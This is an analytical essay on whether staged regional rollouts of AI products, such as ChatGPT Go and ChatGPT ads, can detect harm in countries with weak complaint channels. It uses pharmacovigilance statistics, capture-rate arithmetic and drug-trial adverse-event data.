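# Do Staged Regional Rollouts Detect Harm Where Complaint Channels Are Weak?

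## How staged regional rollouts are meant to reveal harm

In a staged regional rollout, a developer releases a product in some countries or regions first, then decides whether to expand to others based on what it learns there. The developer hopes to discover any serious fault while few people are at risk.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Go, its cheap ChatGPT subscription, in stages, starting in India on 19 August 2025 at 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to start with India and expand after "learning from feedback", as Windows Central's *Sadly you don’t know how to launch in India* (2025) reported. Indonesia followed in September. By then the number of paying ChatGPT subscribers in India had more than doubled, according to Nick Turley, the head of the ChatGPT app, whom Android Authority's *ChatGPT's $4.5 subscription is expanding to more countries* (2025)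 cites. In October OpenAI added 16 more Asian countries, including Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Thailand and Vietnam, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT Go plan to 16 new Asian countries* (2025). By 30 October the plan was available in 98 countries, according to Devicebase's *ChatGPT Go expansion* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's release notes. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI began offering it everywhere ChatGPT is available.

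OpenAI staged a subscription tier and a price rather than a new model. GPT-5, the model behind Go, had come out earlier in August, and people on the free tier could already use it. Go subscribers got ten times as many messages, image generations and file uploads as free users, and twice the memory. So in the early markets, the countries that received the plan first, the rollout raised exposure, meaning the number of people, conversations or hours of use in which harm could occur. OpenAI raised exposure again from 4 November by giving Go away for a year to Indian users who signed up during a promotion. India was by then ChatGPT's second-largest market, according to The Hitavada's *OpenAI’s big bet on India* (2025).

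OpenAI seems to have relied mostly on commercial feedback when it decided to expand ChatGPT Go from India to the rest of the world. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), OpenAI says strong adoption and regular everyday use informed the decision, and it names no measure of harm. That is normal for the launch of a price plan. But Go's smooth expansion is weak evidence about safety, because OpenAI did not say in the announcement what kind of harm would have stopped the rollout.

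### From exposure to a decision

In a staged regional rollout, the developer first releases a product to a limited population. For this to work as a safety measure, someone must notice any harm to users or people around them, connect it with the product, and tell someone else. The account must then reach people who can act on it, and they must take it seriously enough to pause the rollout. If they hear nothing alarming, they expand it.

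The developer controls the first and last steps of this sequence. The steps in between happen in the early market, and if any of them fails, the product looks safe to the developer even when it is causing harm. The capture rate is the share of harmful events that reach the people deciding on expansion, and it should not be expected to be 100% in any system that waits for complaints.

For a staged rollout to reveal harm, someone has to connect the harm with the product, and this step is easy to underrate. Windows Central collected reactions to Go from the social network X, including a fear that the plan would give scammers better tools. If it did, a person who lost money to a fraudulent message written by a chatbot would probably not be a ChatGPT customer and might not know that a chatbot was involved, so the report button inside the app would not help them. The police or a bank might hear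 about the fraud, but neither would have much reason to tell OpenAI.

Pausing a rollout also has limits. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts*, a help page for Android developers, explains that halting a rollout stops new users from getting the update, but users who already have that version keep it. A company that runs its product on its own servers can withdraw a feature from everyone at once. Neither action undoes the harm that people in the early market have already suffered.

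### Why a country is not a random sample

Software engineers also use "staged rollout" to mean releasing a feature to a small random percentage of users, wherever they live. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, described such a system for the ride-hailing company Uber. In their example, a new feature goes to 1% of the American users of one version of the Android app on the first day, then to 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%, one step a day. Until the last step, a second random group of the same size keeps the old version. Software continuously compares the two groups on measures such as the share of sessions that crash or in which login succeeds. It uses a sequential test, which allows repeated looks at the data without increasing false alarms. If the new version does significantly worse, the system alerts the engineers, and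 they or the system can switch the feature off.

The random control group makes the comparison fair. Let *b* be the background rate of some harm, *e* the extra harm from the product, and *c* the capture rate. With random assignment, people with and without the product have the same *b* and, as long as both groups report equally readily, the same *c*. The difference in recorded harm is then *c*(*b* + *e*) − *cb* = *ce*, so poor reporting shrinks the difference but does not reverse its sign.

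Countries differ in both their background rate of cases and the share of cases they record. The difference in recording alone can make a harmful product look protective. In a hypothetical example, both countries have a background rate of 100 cases per million, and the product causes 50 more per million in the early market. If the early market records 20% of its cases and the comparison country records 40%, the early market shows 30 cases per million and the comparison country shows 40.

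Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing changes over time instead of levels, provided that reporting habits hold steady and the two places would otherwise have changed in parallel. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) describes a test on a Japanese platform for short-term jobs, where researchers changed the recommendations in one prefecture but not in another. They used whole prefectures because people look for work across local boundaries, which would have made smaller areas harder to compare. With only one region on each side, the paper presents its estimates as evidence about that particular rollout and makes no strong claim to statistical inference. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) explains that the power of a regional experiment depends on the number of regions, so one with few regions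 has little power. A launch in India alone would count as one region, even though it involves well over a billion people.

There are still good reasons to release country by country. Prices, payment methods and laws differ between countries, and some effects appear only when many people in one place use a product together, so a random 1% of users cannot reveal them. Random selection also does not help people the experiment leaves out. Zhao and colleagues note that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still go wrong when released to all cities, because the test under-represented some of the people the feature now reaches. A developer can combine the two methods. Google, for example, lets Android developers release to a chosen percentage of users within chosen countries, which keeps a local control group. But this does not help detect harms that do not show up in crash counts and login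 rates, such as bad medical advice that a user believed.

### Complaint channels and what they depend on

To find harms like that, the developer must either receive a complaint or search for them. A complaint channel is any route by which a harmed person's experience can reach someone able to act, such as a report button in the product, a doctor, a regulator, a journalist, a campaign group or a court.

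Medicine has the most developed vocabulary for ways of detecting harm. Passive reporting waits for someone to send a report, while active surveillance looks for harm in a defined population whether or not anyone complains. The FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), the US drug regulator's guidance on monitoring medicines after they enter use, gives examples of both. Its standard example of passive reporting is the spontaneous report, an unsolicited message from a health professional or consumer to a company or an authority about a suspected drug reaction. For active surveillance, staff might send a questionnaire to every patient who fills a certain prescription, or review medical records at selected hospitals. Companies can also prompt doctors to report during the first months of sales, but the FDA still classes these reports as spontaneous because prompting does not make the reporting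 complete.

Passive reports are inexpensive to collect and can reveal rare events that trials were too small to find. But the reports alone do not show how many people took the product. For vaccines, the Global Vaccine Data Network's *Overview of vaccine safety surveillance and the essential role of background rates* notes that passive reports also include no untreated group for comparison. According to the FDA, reporting rates change with media attention, regulatory activity and the time since launch, and the absence of a signal (a pattern strong enough to justify an investigation) does not establish that there is no problem.

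How well passive reporting works in an early market depends on at least four local conditions. One is whether there is a clinic, hotline or regulator to receive complaints, with staff to read them.

Press freedom matters because a newspaper can reach a developer when an individual cannot. India ranked 151st in Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index in 2025, the year Go launched, and 157th of 180 countries in 2026 (Gupta, *Beyond the Ranking*, 2026). Cambodia, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Laos, all in Go's October group, rank 151st to 154th (The Indian Panorama, *India behind Pakistan, Bangladesh on World Press Freedom Index*, 2026). But Timor-Leste, which joined in the same month, ranks 30th, ahead of Australia (Kashmir Times, *Press Freedom Falls to a 25-Year Low Worldwide*, 2026).

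AI systems and automated filters are usually less reliable in low-resource languages, which have little digital text. Harm may therefore be more frequent where these languages are spoken, and complaints written in them are harder for the developer to read or sort. As a result, the places with the most harm to report can have the lowest capture rate.

The last condition is legal recourse. The World Justice Project (2025) ranks India 114th of 143 countries on civil justice. Strength in one channel does not guarantee strength in the others. The same index ranks the United States 112th on a narrower measure, whether people can reach and afford the civil courts, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (2025). Recourse can also depend on a company's terms of use. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* cover residents of the European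 Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, quotes a clause from the company's EU terms that lets users take a dispute to their local courts. People elsewhere accept separate terms. "Weak-channel country" is therefore shorthand for a place where most routes are poor, and a country's channels can be weak for one kind of harm and adequate for another.

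### Which countries go first

OpenAI has also used something close to the reverse order. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company announced in March that Canada, Australia and New Zealand would come next, and by August it had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Another 31 European countries were to follow later that month, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). This time the company named signals that bear on harm: no impact on its consumer trust metrics, and few users dismissing the ads. These are better signals than sales figures, but they would still miss a misleading ad that people believed and therefore didn't dismiss.

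The effect of rollout order depends on the type of harm. Some harms come from defects that affect people wherever they use the product, while others depend on a language, law or institution that only some countries have.

If a product launches first in countries with strong complaint channels, common harms are most likely to surface early. The first stage cannot reveal harms specific to the later countries, because nobody there has the product yet. Those harms begin after expansion, in places where it is hard to complain, and when the developer can already cite a clean record.

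If a product launches first in countries with weak complaint channels, a harm common to all countries may occur there without the developer hearing of it, then recur as the product expands. Complaints from countries with strong channels will perhaps reveal it later, but by then many more people will have the product, and the first people it hurt may never have had a remedy. Harms specific to the first countries at least occur before the decision to expand, but the developer still has to hear of them through the same poor channels.

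So releasing first where complaint is easy catches common harms better, but neither order does much to reveal local harms in countries with weak complaint channels unless the developer looks for them. ChatGPT Go was a mild case of releasing first where channels are weak, because many faults could also surface elsewhere. A fault in GPT-5 could surface among free users anywhere, and one that appeared only under heavy use could surface among subscribers to the $20 plan in richer countries. Only the early markets could reveal how heavy use affected people who had not been able to afford it before.

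### The case for learning from use, and Orembo's objection

OpenAI's general argument for releasing products in steps is called iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single sudden jump. The company therefore treated existing systems with outsized caution and initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from real use of the present one, while society adapts and the stakes are lower than they will be later. But OpenAI accepts that some future models may carry unacceptable risks, and it mentions constrained environments and trusted users as possible answers.

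The strongest argument for staged rollouts is that laboratory tests miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) repeats this argument after the company paused internal use of a model whose failures its evaluations had not caught. It concludes that testing needs close monitoring and the ability to roll back. That approach depends heavily on monitoring, and a company can watch its own staff use a model far more closely than it can watch what happens to a family in rural Laos after a chatbot's answer.

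In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, a researcher at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, separates model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise from how a system interacts with the institution using it and the society around it. Examples of deployment risks are a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers, or an automated welfare system with no avenue for appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do this kind of damage in a new country, because the institutions and society around it are different there.

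Orembo then argues that AI safety policy tools such as risk tiers, transparency reports and voluntary commitments depend on working courts, data protection authorities with real powers, and a press and civil society able to expose failures. These institutions "convert disclosure into consequences", and without them the same tools stop working or cause new harms. Orembo also cites a preliminary report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presented at a UN meeting in July 2026, which described machine translations that changed "antibiotics" to "insecticides". Frontier evaluations rarely include the languages in which such errors happen.

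Orembo writes about safety policy in general, but the argument also applies to staged regional rollouts, which rely on local institutions to turn harm into information. The article gives examples but no rates, so it cannot show how much harm goes unreported. It does not contradict OpenAI on the value of real-world use, since the mistranslated antibiotics are the kind of failure that such use reveals and laboratory tests miss. They disagree about who is in a position to notice these failures. OpenAI lists continuous monitoring after release among its defences, which would matter most where few people complain, if it works in the languages they use. Orembo would give local bodies more of this work, through a regional safety institute under the African Union and a formal role for civil society groups, which often encounter these harms long before they reach any official reporting system.

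## What the absence of complaints can and cannot prove

When a developer hears of no harm in an early market, the product may be safe, it may have too few users for the harm to show, or complaints may not be reaching the developer. Calculating the expected number of reports, *N* × *p* × *q*, shows how far each explanation can account for the lack of reports. Here *N* is the exposure (the number of users), *p* is the harm rate (the chance that the product harms any one user during the stage), and *q* is the capture rate (the share of harms reported to the developer).

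Suppose a million people in the early market use a new chatbot feature, and it harms 1 in 20,000 of them, or 50 people. If 10% of those harms are reported to the developer, it should expect 5 reports. If 1% are reported, it should expect 0.5, or about one report for every two such launches. Even the lower rate is plausible. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) cites research in which only 1 in 70 adverse drug reactions reached the reporting system.

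### Six points at which a report can fail

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public incident database, a collection of reported AI harms compiled mostly from news. A harm has to pass much the same stages to reach a developer. Take a hypothetical parent in the early market who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a sick child's medicine:

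- Detection: someone notices that the child is getting worse.
- Attribution: the parent or a nurse connects this with the chatbot's answer.
- Recording: someone writes down what happened, or keeps the conversation.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who is willing to report it.
- Capture: the developer's system takes in the report and does not discard it, for example because a filter cannot read the language.
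- Scope: the reviewer files it as a safety problem, not as a grumble about answer quality.

Capture is one of the six stages in this list, while the capture rate is the share of cases that pass all six. If 68% of cases pass each stage, the capture rate is 0.68⁶, or about 10%. If 46% pass each stage, it is about 1%. So a country that does about a third worse than another at every stage sends on only a tenth as many reports from the same number of cases, although no single stage looks broken. Repairing one stage would still leave the rate low. If the developer hired enough speakers of the local language to raise the capture stage from 46% to 100%, the overall rate would rise only from about 1% to about 2%.

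People can fail to recognise that a drug caused harm even when doctors are watching the patient closely. *Reported drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for malignant neoplasm progression in FAERS*, a study of reports sent to the US drug regulator, notes that people often attribute a growing tumour to the natural course of the disease or to a treatment that isn't working. They may then never report it as a possible drug reaction.

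The multiplication is exact only if each percentage is measured among the cases that passed the earlier stages. Multiplying averages measured separately can give a very wrong result. Suppose that half of the harmed people are well connected and their cases pass each of six stages 90% of the time, while the other half's cases pass each stage 10% of the time. The average at every stage is 50%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But the true capture rate is 27%, because about 53% of cases from the well-connected group pass all six stages, compared with one in a million from the other group. So even when the overall capture rate is fairly high, almost no complaints may get through from many of the people harmed.

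Mengesha and colleagues expect the same people to lose out at several stages. If a chatbot in the United States gives a shocking answer that spreads on social media, the incident is very likely to enter a database. They contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. None of those people can afford to pursue a claim, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

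### The chance of hearing nothing

Each user has a probability *pq* of suffering harm that gets reported. If users' experiences are independent, the chance of no reports from *N* users is (1 − *pq*)^*N*, which is approximately e^(−*Npq*) when *pq* is small. The number of reports then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If λ = *Npq* is the expected number of reports, the chance of exactly *k* reports is about e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!.

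For the million users and 50 harmed people, the formula gives these results:

| Capture rate | Expected reports | Chance of no reports | Chance of three or more | Users needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 0.7% | 87.5% | 600,000 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 61% | 1.4% | 6 million |

In drug monitoring, analysts usually require at least three reports, as well as a statistical test, before they flag a combination of drug and event (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*). A single report may be a coincidence, and a busy reviewer can easily set it aside.

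The last column gives the number of users needed to reduce the chance of receiving no reports to 5%. *Npq* must then equal the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3, so *N* is 3/(*pq*). For a 95% chance of at least three reports, *Npq* must be about 6.3, which means about 1.3 million users at 10% capture and 12.6 million at 1%. Timor-Leste, one of the countries in the ChatGPT Go rollout, has far fewer than 12.6 million inhabitants.

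Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992), in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, used a Poisson model to calculate the chance of receiving at least one report about a drug and the chance of correctly concluding that the link was not a coincidence. These chances depended on the number of patients, the reporting rate, the strength of the drug's effect and how common the event is without the drug. Both were generally low. The researchers inferred that when spontaneous reports reveal a new risk, the drug probably has a strong effect. If this carries over to other products, the harms that developers learn about through complaints will mostly be large.

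Assuming that harmed people report independently can also make a lack of reports look more reassuring than it is. Suppose the 50 harmed people were patients at five clinics that used the chatbot, ten at each. Each clinic has a 10% chance of reporting all its cases, and otherwise reports none. The developer would still receive 5 reports on average, but the chance of receiving none rises from 0.7% to 0.9⁵, or 59%.

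### What zero reports rule out

The same formula also shows which harm rates are still plausible when no one has complained. If the true rate were above 3/(*Nq*), the chance of receiving no complaints would be less than 5%, so 3/(*Nq*) is an upper 95% limit. When the capture rate is 100%, the limit is 3/*N*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations.

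*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a hypothetical new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new agent had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's reaction rate at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate, so the absence of reactions does not show that the new agent is safer.

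If a million users report no harm, a developer who assumes every harm is reported would put the upper limit on the rate of harm at 3 in a million. If only 10% of harms are reported, the limit is about 30 in a million, and if only 1% are, it is about 300 in a million. At 1% reporting, a million users without a complaint provide only as much evidence of safety as 10,000 users would if every harm were reported.

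Multiplying the limit on the harm rate by the number of users, *N*, gives a limit of 3/*q* on the number of people who may have been harmed without any complaint reaching the developer. This is 30 people at 10% capture and 300 at 1%, regardless of *N*. A larger early market therefore reduces the limit on the harm rate, but not the limit on the number of people already harmed.

Drug regulators try to distinguish all the users of a drug from those who were observed. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, regulatory guidance emphasises the rule of three, which uses the number of patients studied, and advises companies against estimating how common an adverse event is from spontaneous reports. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool trials, recommends asking of any claim of zero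 events how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long.

The upper limit is a worst case, not a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from a prior, a statement of what one believed before seeing the data. In their example, a doctor expects the new contrast agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that it is less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, that doctor's upper limit would be 0.11% instead of 1.8%. But when there are no events, the limit depends heavily on the choice of prior. Several supposedly neutral priors, meant to express no opinion, gave limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

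A developer can also reasonably use a prior based on laboratory tests or a similar product. Such a prior is more convincing for a fault that affects users everywhere than for one that depends on the Lao language or on how a rural clinic works, because earlier tests are less likely to have covered those. Ranking countries by their upper limits would be a mistake, since the country with the weakest reporting would appear the most dangerous only because the developer knew least about it.

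### Silence as evidence

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the common saying. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) considers the argument "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". Logic textbooks traditionally count such arguments from ignorance as fallacies, but researchers rely on them all the time. The paper uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that the argument's strength depends partly on the test's sensitivity, which is the chance that it would have revealed a side effect if there were one.

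The rollout tests for harm by waiting for at least one report. The sensitivity of this test is 1 − e^(−*Npq*), which is 99.3% at 10% capture and 39% at 1%. The same information is easier to use as a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of silence if the product is harmful divided by the chance of silence if it is harmless. If a harmless product attracts no complaints, the second chance is 1 and the ratio is e^(−*Npq*). After silence, the developer multiplies its earlier odds that the product is harmful by this ratio to get the updated odds.

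Suppose the developer begins by thinking it equally likely that the feature harms 1 in 20,000 users and that it harms no one. If the feature reaches a million users and the developer receives no complaints, the probability of harm should fall from 50% to 0.7% at a capture rate of 10%, but only to 38% at a rate of 1% and to 49% at 0.1%. As the capture rate approaches zero, an absence of complaints becomes about equally likely whether or not the feature is harmful, so it should hardly change the developer's estimate.

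The absence of complaints is also weaker evidence against rarer harms, even when complaint channels are good. If the feature harmed one user in a million, the likelihood ratio at 10% capture would be 0.90. So it may be good evidence that a product does not often injure people, but almost no evidence that it never kills anyone.

Hahn and colleagues give an everyday example. Someone organising a staff picnic is asked whether Smith is coming, and answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. That is a good reason to expect Smith if everyone else has replied, but not if no one has. The organiser can count the replies, but a developer cannot count the harmed people who would have complained if they had known how, so it has to estimate the capture rate some other way.

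### When the capture rate is unknown or uneven

The number of reports depends on the share of users harmed (*p*) multiplied by the share of harmed users who report it (*q*), so neither can be worked out from reports alone. Five reports from a million users could mean that 50 people were harmed and 10% reported it, or that 500 were harmed and 1% reported it.

When the capture rate is uncertain, silence is less informative than the average rate suggests. Suppose the developer thinks rates of 10% and 1% are equally likely. The average rate, 5.5%, would give a 6% chance of silence from a harmful product. The correct method is to average the chances of silence at the two rates, 0.7% and 61%, which gives 31%. If the product is in fact harmful, silence also makes the 1% rate about 90 times as likely as the 10% rate, so the developer has mostly learned that its complaint channel is poor.

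The people most at risk may also be the least likely to complain. Suppose that 900,000 of the million users speak the country's main language, and the feature harms 9 of them. The other 100,000 speak a low-resource language, and the feature harms 41 of them because its answers in that language are worse. The capture rate is 10% for the first group and 1% for the second. A developer who averages the rate over all users would get 9.1%, expect 4.6 reports, and put the chance of no reports at 1%. The developer should instead average over harmed people, which gives a rate of only 2.6%, 1.3 expected reports, and a 27% chance of no reports.

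Any report that arrives will probably mislead the developer about who is at risk. In this example, about 69% of reports come from speakers of the main language, who suffer 18% of the harm. An engineer who fixed the problem only for the people who complained would leave most of the harm in place.

### Complaints that the product did not cause

The example so far leaves out complaints about harm that the product didn't cause. Some users will fall ill, lose money or have a crisis for unrelated reasons, and some of them will blame the product. Suppose that 200 of the million users would have suffered the same kind of harm anyway, and that their cases reach the developer at the same capture rate as cases the product caused. If that rate is 10%, a harmless feature produces 20 reports on average and the harmful one produces 25.

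To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, the developer must now set the alarm level at 29 reports when 10% of harms are captured. With the harmful feature, the chance of reaching that level is only 24%. At 1% capture, the average number of reports is 2 without the harm and 2.5 with it, the alarm level is 6, and the chance of detection is about 4%. Without background complaints, three reports would have been enough, and the chance of getting them at 10% capture was 87.5%.

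Background complaints can be used to test the channel. If 200 users suffer coincidental harm and the capture rate is 10%, the chance of receiving no reports is about one in 500 million. A developer who receives no complaints from a large early market should therefore suspect the channel before concluding that the product is safe. The same applies to a country whose users never complain even about crashes or billing. The presence of such complaints is weaker evidence that the channel would capture harm, because a user who has been charged twice knows whom to blame, while one who has followed bad medical advice may not.

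### Reports that arrive after the decision

A report can also arrive too late to inform a rollout. Mengesha and colleagues note that news articles about an AI incident often appear days, months or even years after it, partly because journalists return to a story to analyse it. ChatGPT Go went from one country to 98 in 72 days, so an article published months after an incident in the first country could appear after that expansion.

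Suppose that a stage lasts 90 days, harm occurs evenly throughout, and reports take an average of 180 days to arrive, with exponentially distributed delays. By the end of the stage, about 21% of the eventual reports have arrived. At 10% capture, the expected number of reports at the time of the decision falls from 5 to 1.1, and the chance of receiving no reports rises from 0.7% to 34%. At 1% capture, that chance rises from 61% to 90%. If the average delay were 30 days, 68% of the reports would have arrived in time.

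Reporting delays are a bigger problem when the number of users grows rapidly, because most users have then joined recently and any harm to them is recent too. The developer can partly correct for this by counting only users who joined long enough ago for a report to have arrived, or by waiting longer before expanding. Neither correction helps with a harm that takes longer than the stage to develop, such as dependence on a chatbot after a year of daily use. The rate of such harm during the stage is zero, so even perfect reporting would find nothing.

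### What ratios can correct

Because passive reports do not show how many people took a drug, raw counts are a poor guide to risk. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug study, gives the example of two human painkillers. In 2024 there were 727 reports of adverse reactions to paracetamol and 10 to meloxicam, a difference that probably reflects how many people take paracetamol more than how dangerous it is. Tubert-Bitter, Begaud and colleagues point out in *Comparing the toxicity of two drugs in the framework of spontaneous reporting* that even when two drugs are prescribed equally often, comparing counts is unreliable if people report reactions to one more readily than to the other.

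Analysts often address this with the reporting odds ratio. They sort all reports into four groups: *a* reports link the product of interest with the harm of interest, *b* link that product with other harms, *c* link other products with that harm, and *d* link other products with other harms. The ratio is *ad*/*bc*. A value well above 1 means the harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that product.

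Van der Heijden and colleagues worked out which kinds of under-reporting distort the ratio. In the hypothetical figures below, a developer compares a new chatbot with its other products in the same country. The first row shows the true number of events, and the other rows show the expected number of reports.

| Reporting pattern | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True events | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 5 |
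| 10% of everything | 5 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 10%, but half that for the new chatbot | 2.5 | 50 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 10%, but a fifth of that for this harm, whatever the product | 1 | 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 10%, but a fifth of that for this harm from the new chatbot only | 1 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 |

Poor reporting across a whole country cancels out because it affects the top and bottom of the fraction equally. Reluctance to complain about one product, or about one embarrassing kind of harm, also cancels out. But if people are especially unlikely to report this harm from this product, the ratio changes, and in the last row the warning disappears. Van der Heijden and colleagues show that no one can estimate this distortion from the reports alone. Estimating it requires outside knowledge of why people report.

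Patients on chemotherapy often lose their hair, but they and their doctors rarely report it because they accept it as part of a necessary treatment. Hair loss is a rare reaction to terbinafine, an antifungal drug that people mostly take for unsightly nails, but it is reported relatively often. Similarly, users who expect a chatbot to answer poorly in their own language might blame themselves for trusting a bad answer, but complain if a bank gave them the same advice.

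Comparisons over time also depend on errors cancelling out. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that conversations in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the rate of bad responses fell. These estimates rest on many assumptions, but an error that is the same in both years does not affect the trend. A new early market has no previous year to compare with, and reporting habits are likely to shift in the first months after a launch.

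The odds ratio also usually requires at least three reports of the harm, but at 1% capture the new chatbot in the table would produce only half a report on average. Cutroneo and colleagues add that the ratio measures how often people report something, not how often it happens, and that it should only be a first screen before experts read the individual cases. The ratio can also miss a product that is worse in every respect. If the new chatbot doubled every kind of harm, *a* and *b* would both double, and the ratio would stay the same.

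## Adverse events under one protocol in different countries

Researchers cannot estimate the capture rate from reports alone. They also need to know how many people were exposed and to look for harm in the same way everywhere. Multinational drug trials come close to meeting these conditions. The sponsor, usually a drug company, writes a single protocol for all countries and hires doctors to follow it. The doctors see each patient at regular intervals and record every adverse event, meaning any unwanted medical occurrence, whether or not the drug caused it.

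The placebo groups are especially useful because the drug cannot cause differences between them. If two regions record different rates of adverse events in their placebo groups, either the patients' health or the way events are recorded must differ. Comparing the drug and placebo groups within a region then shows how much of the drug's extra harm gets recorded there.

Unlike chatbot users, trial patients have a doctor who asks about problems, so any shortfall in recording that persists in a trial is probably larger in ordinary use.

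### How often inspectors visit foreign trials

Glickman and colleagues reported in 2009 that the 20 largest US drug companies were running a third of their trials only at foreign sites. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) cited that figure in *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) and found that 80% of the marketing applications the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008 contained foreign trial data. FDA inspectors had visited 45 of the 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of the 5,459 American ones (1.9%).

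FDA inspectors went to 20 of the 72 countries involved. They did not inspect any sites in Peru, which had 13,628 participants, but they also did not inspect any in Denmark or Norway, so the FDA was not simply avoiding poorer countries. Each inspection cost about $40,000, and inspectors usually had one week, including travel. Critics of trials in developing countries worried about consent and local oversight as well as data. Consent and oversight were both at issue in the Trovan antibiotic trial in Nigeria and the HPV vaccine studies in India.

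More recent figures do not show whether coverage of foreign sites has improved. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 inspections of trial doctors, up from 437 in 2021, but combines foreign and domestic visits and does not give the number of sites. Part of that rise is a recovery from earlier declines. The US Government Accountability Office found that research inspections had fallen since 2017, according to Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies*, and the FDA paused routine visits during the pandemic. Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends* counts around 650 research inspections of all kinds in fiscal 2021 and over 1,000 in fiscal 2024. Failure to report or record adverse events is among the most common problems inspectors find at trial sites.

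Early-stage testing has continued to move abroad. Bollyky (2026) told a US House committee that China and a handful of other countries gained most because they offered a faster route to a first trial in humans. The FDA accepts data from these trials if they followed good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials, and if the agency can check the data on site when it thinks this necessary. In September 2026 the agency published *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026). It plans more foreign inspections, including of the earliest trials, and will disclose more about sites it cannot enter, according to Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026). In November the House Select Committee on the CCP announced in *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) that the agency had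 been unable to inspect a site there.

So for most foreign sites, the evidence that doctors recorded adverse events properly comes from the sponsor's own monitoring and from the data themselves.

### What the placebo groups recorded

*Comparing recruitment, retention, and safety reporting among geographic regions* (Grill, Raman and colleagues, 2015) combined data from four large trials sponsored by the drug company Eli Lilly. The trials enrolled 4,694 patients with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease in 31 countries. Two tested semagacestat, a pill, and two tested solanezumab, an antibody given by infusion. Every patient had a caregiver who spent at least ten hours a week with them and came to the visits or was available by telephone. Adverse events were counted only if they began or got worse after the initial assessments.

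The table shows the average number of adverse events per patient per month. The "increase" column is the semagacestat rate minus the placebo rate in the same trials.

| Region | Placebo (semagacestat trials) | Semagacestat, 140 mg | Increase | Placebo (solanezumab trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.52 | 1.10 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Western Europe/Israel | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Australia/South Africa | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
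| Asia without Japan | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Eastern Europe/Russia | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| South America/Mexico | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Japan | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

In the semagacestat trials, doctors in Eastern Europe and Russia recorded 60% as many adverse events per placebo patient as doctors in North America, and doctors in Japan recorded 27% as many. In the solanezumab trials, the figures were 48% and 40%. Both pairs of trials show large gaps in the same direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

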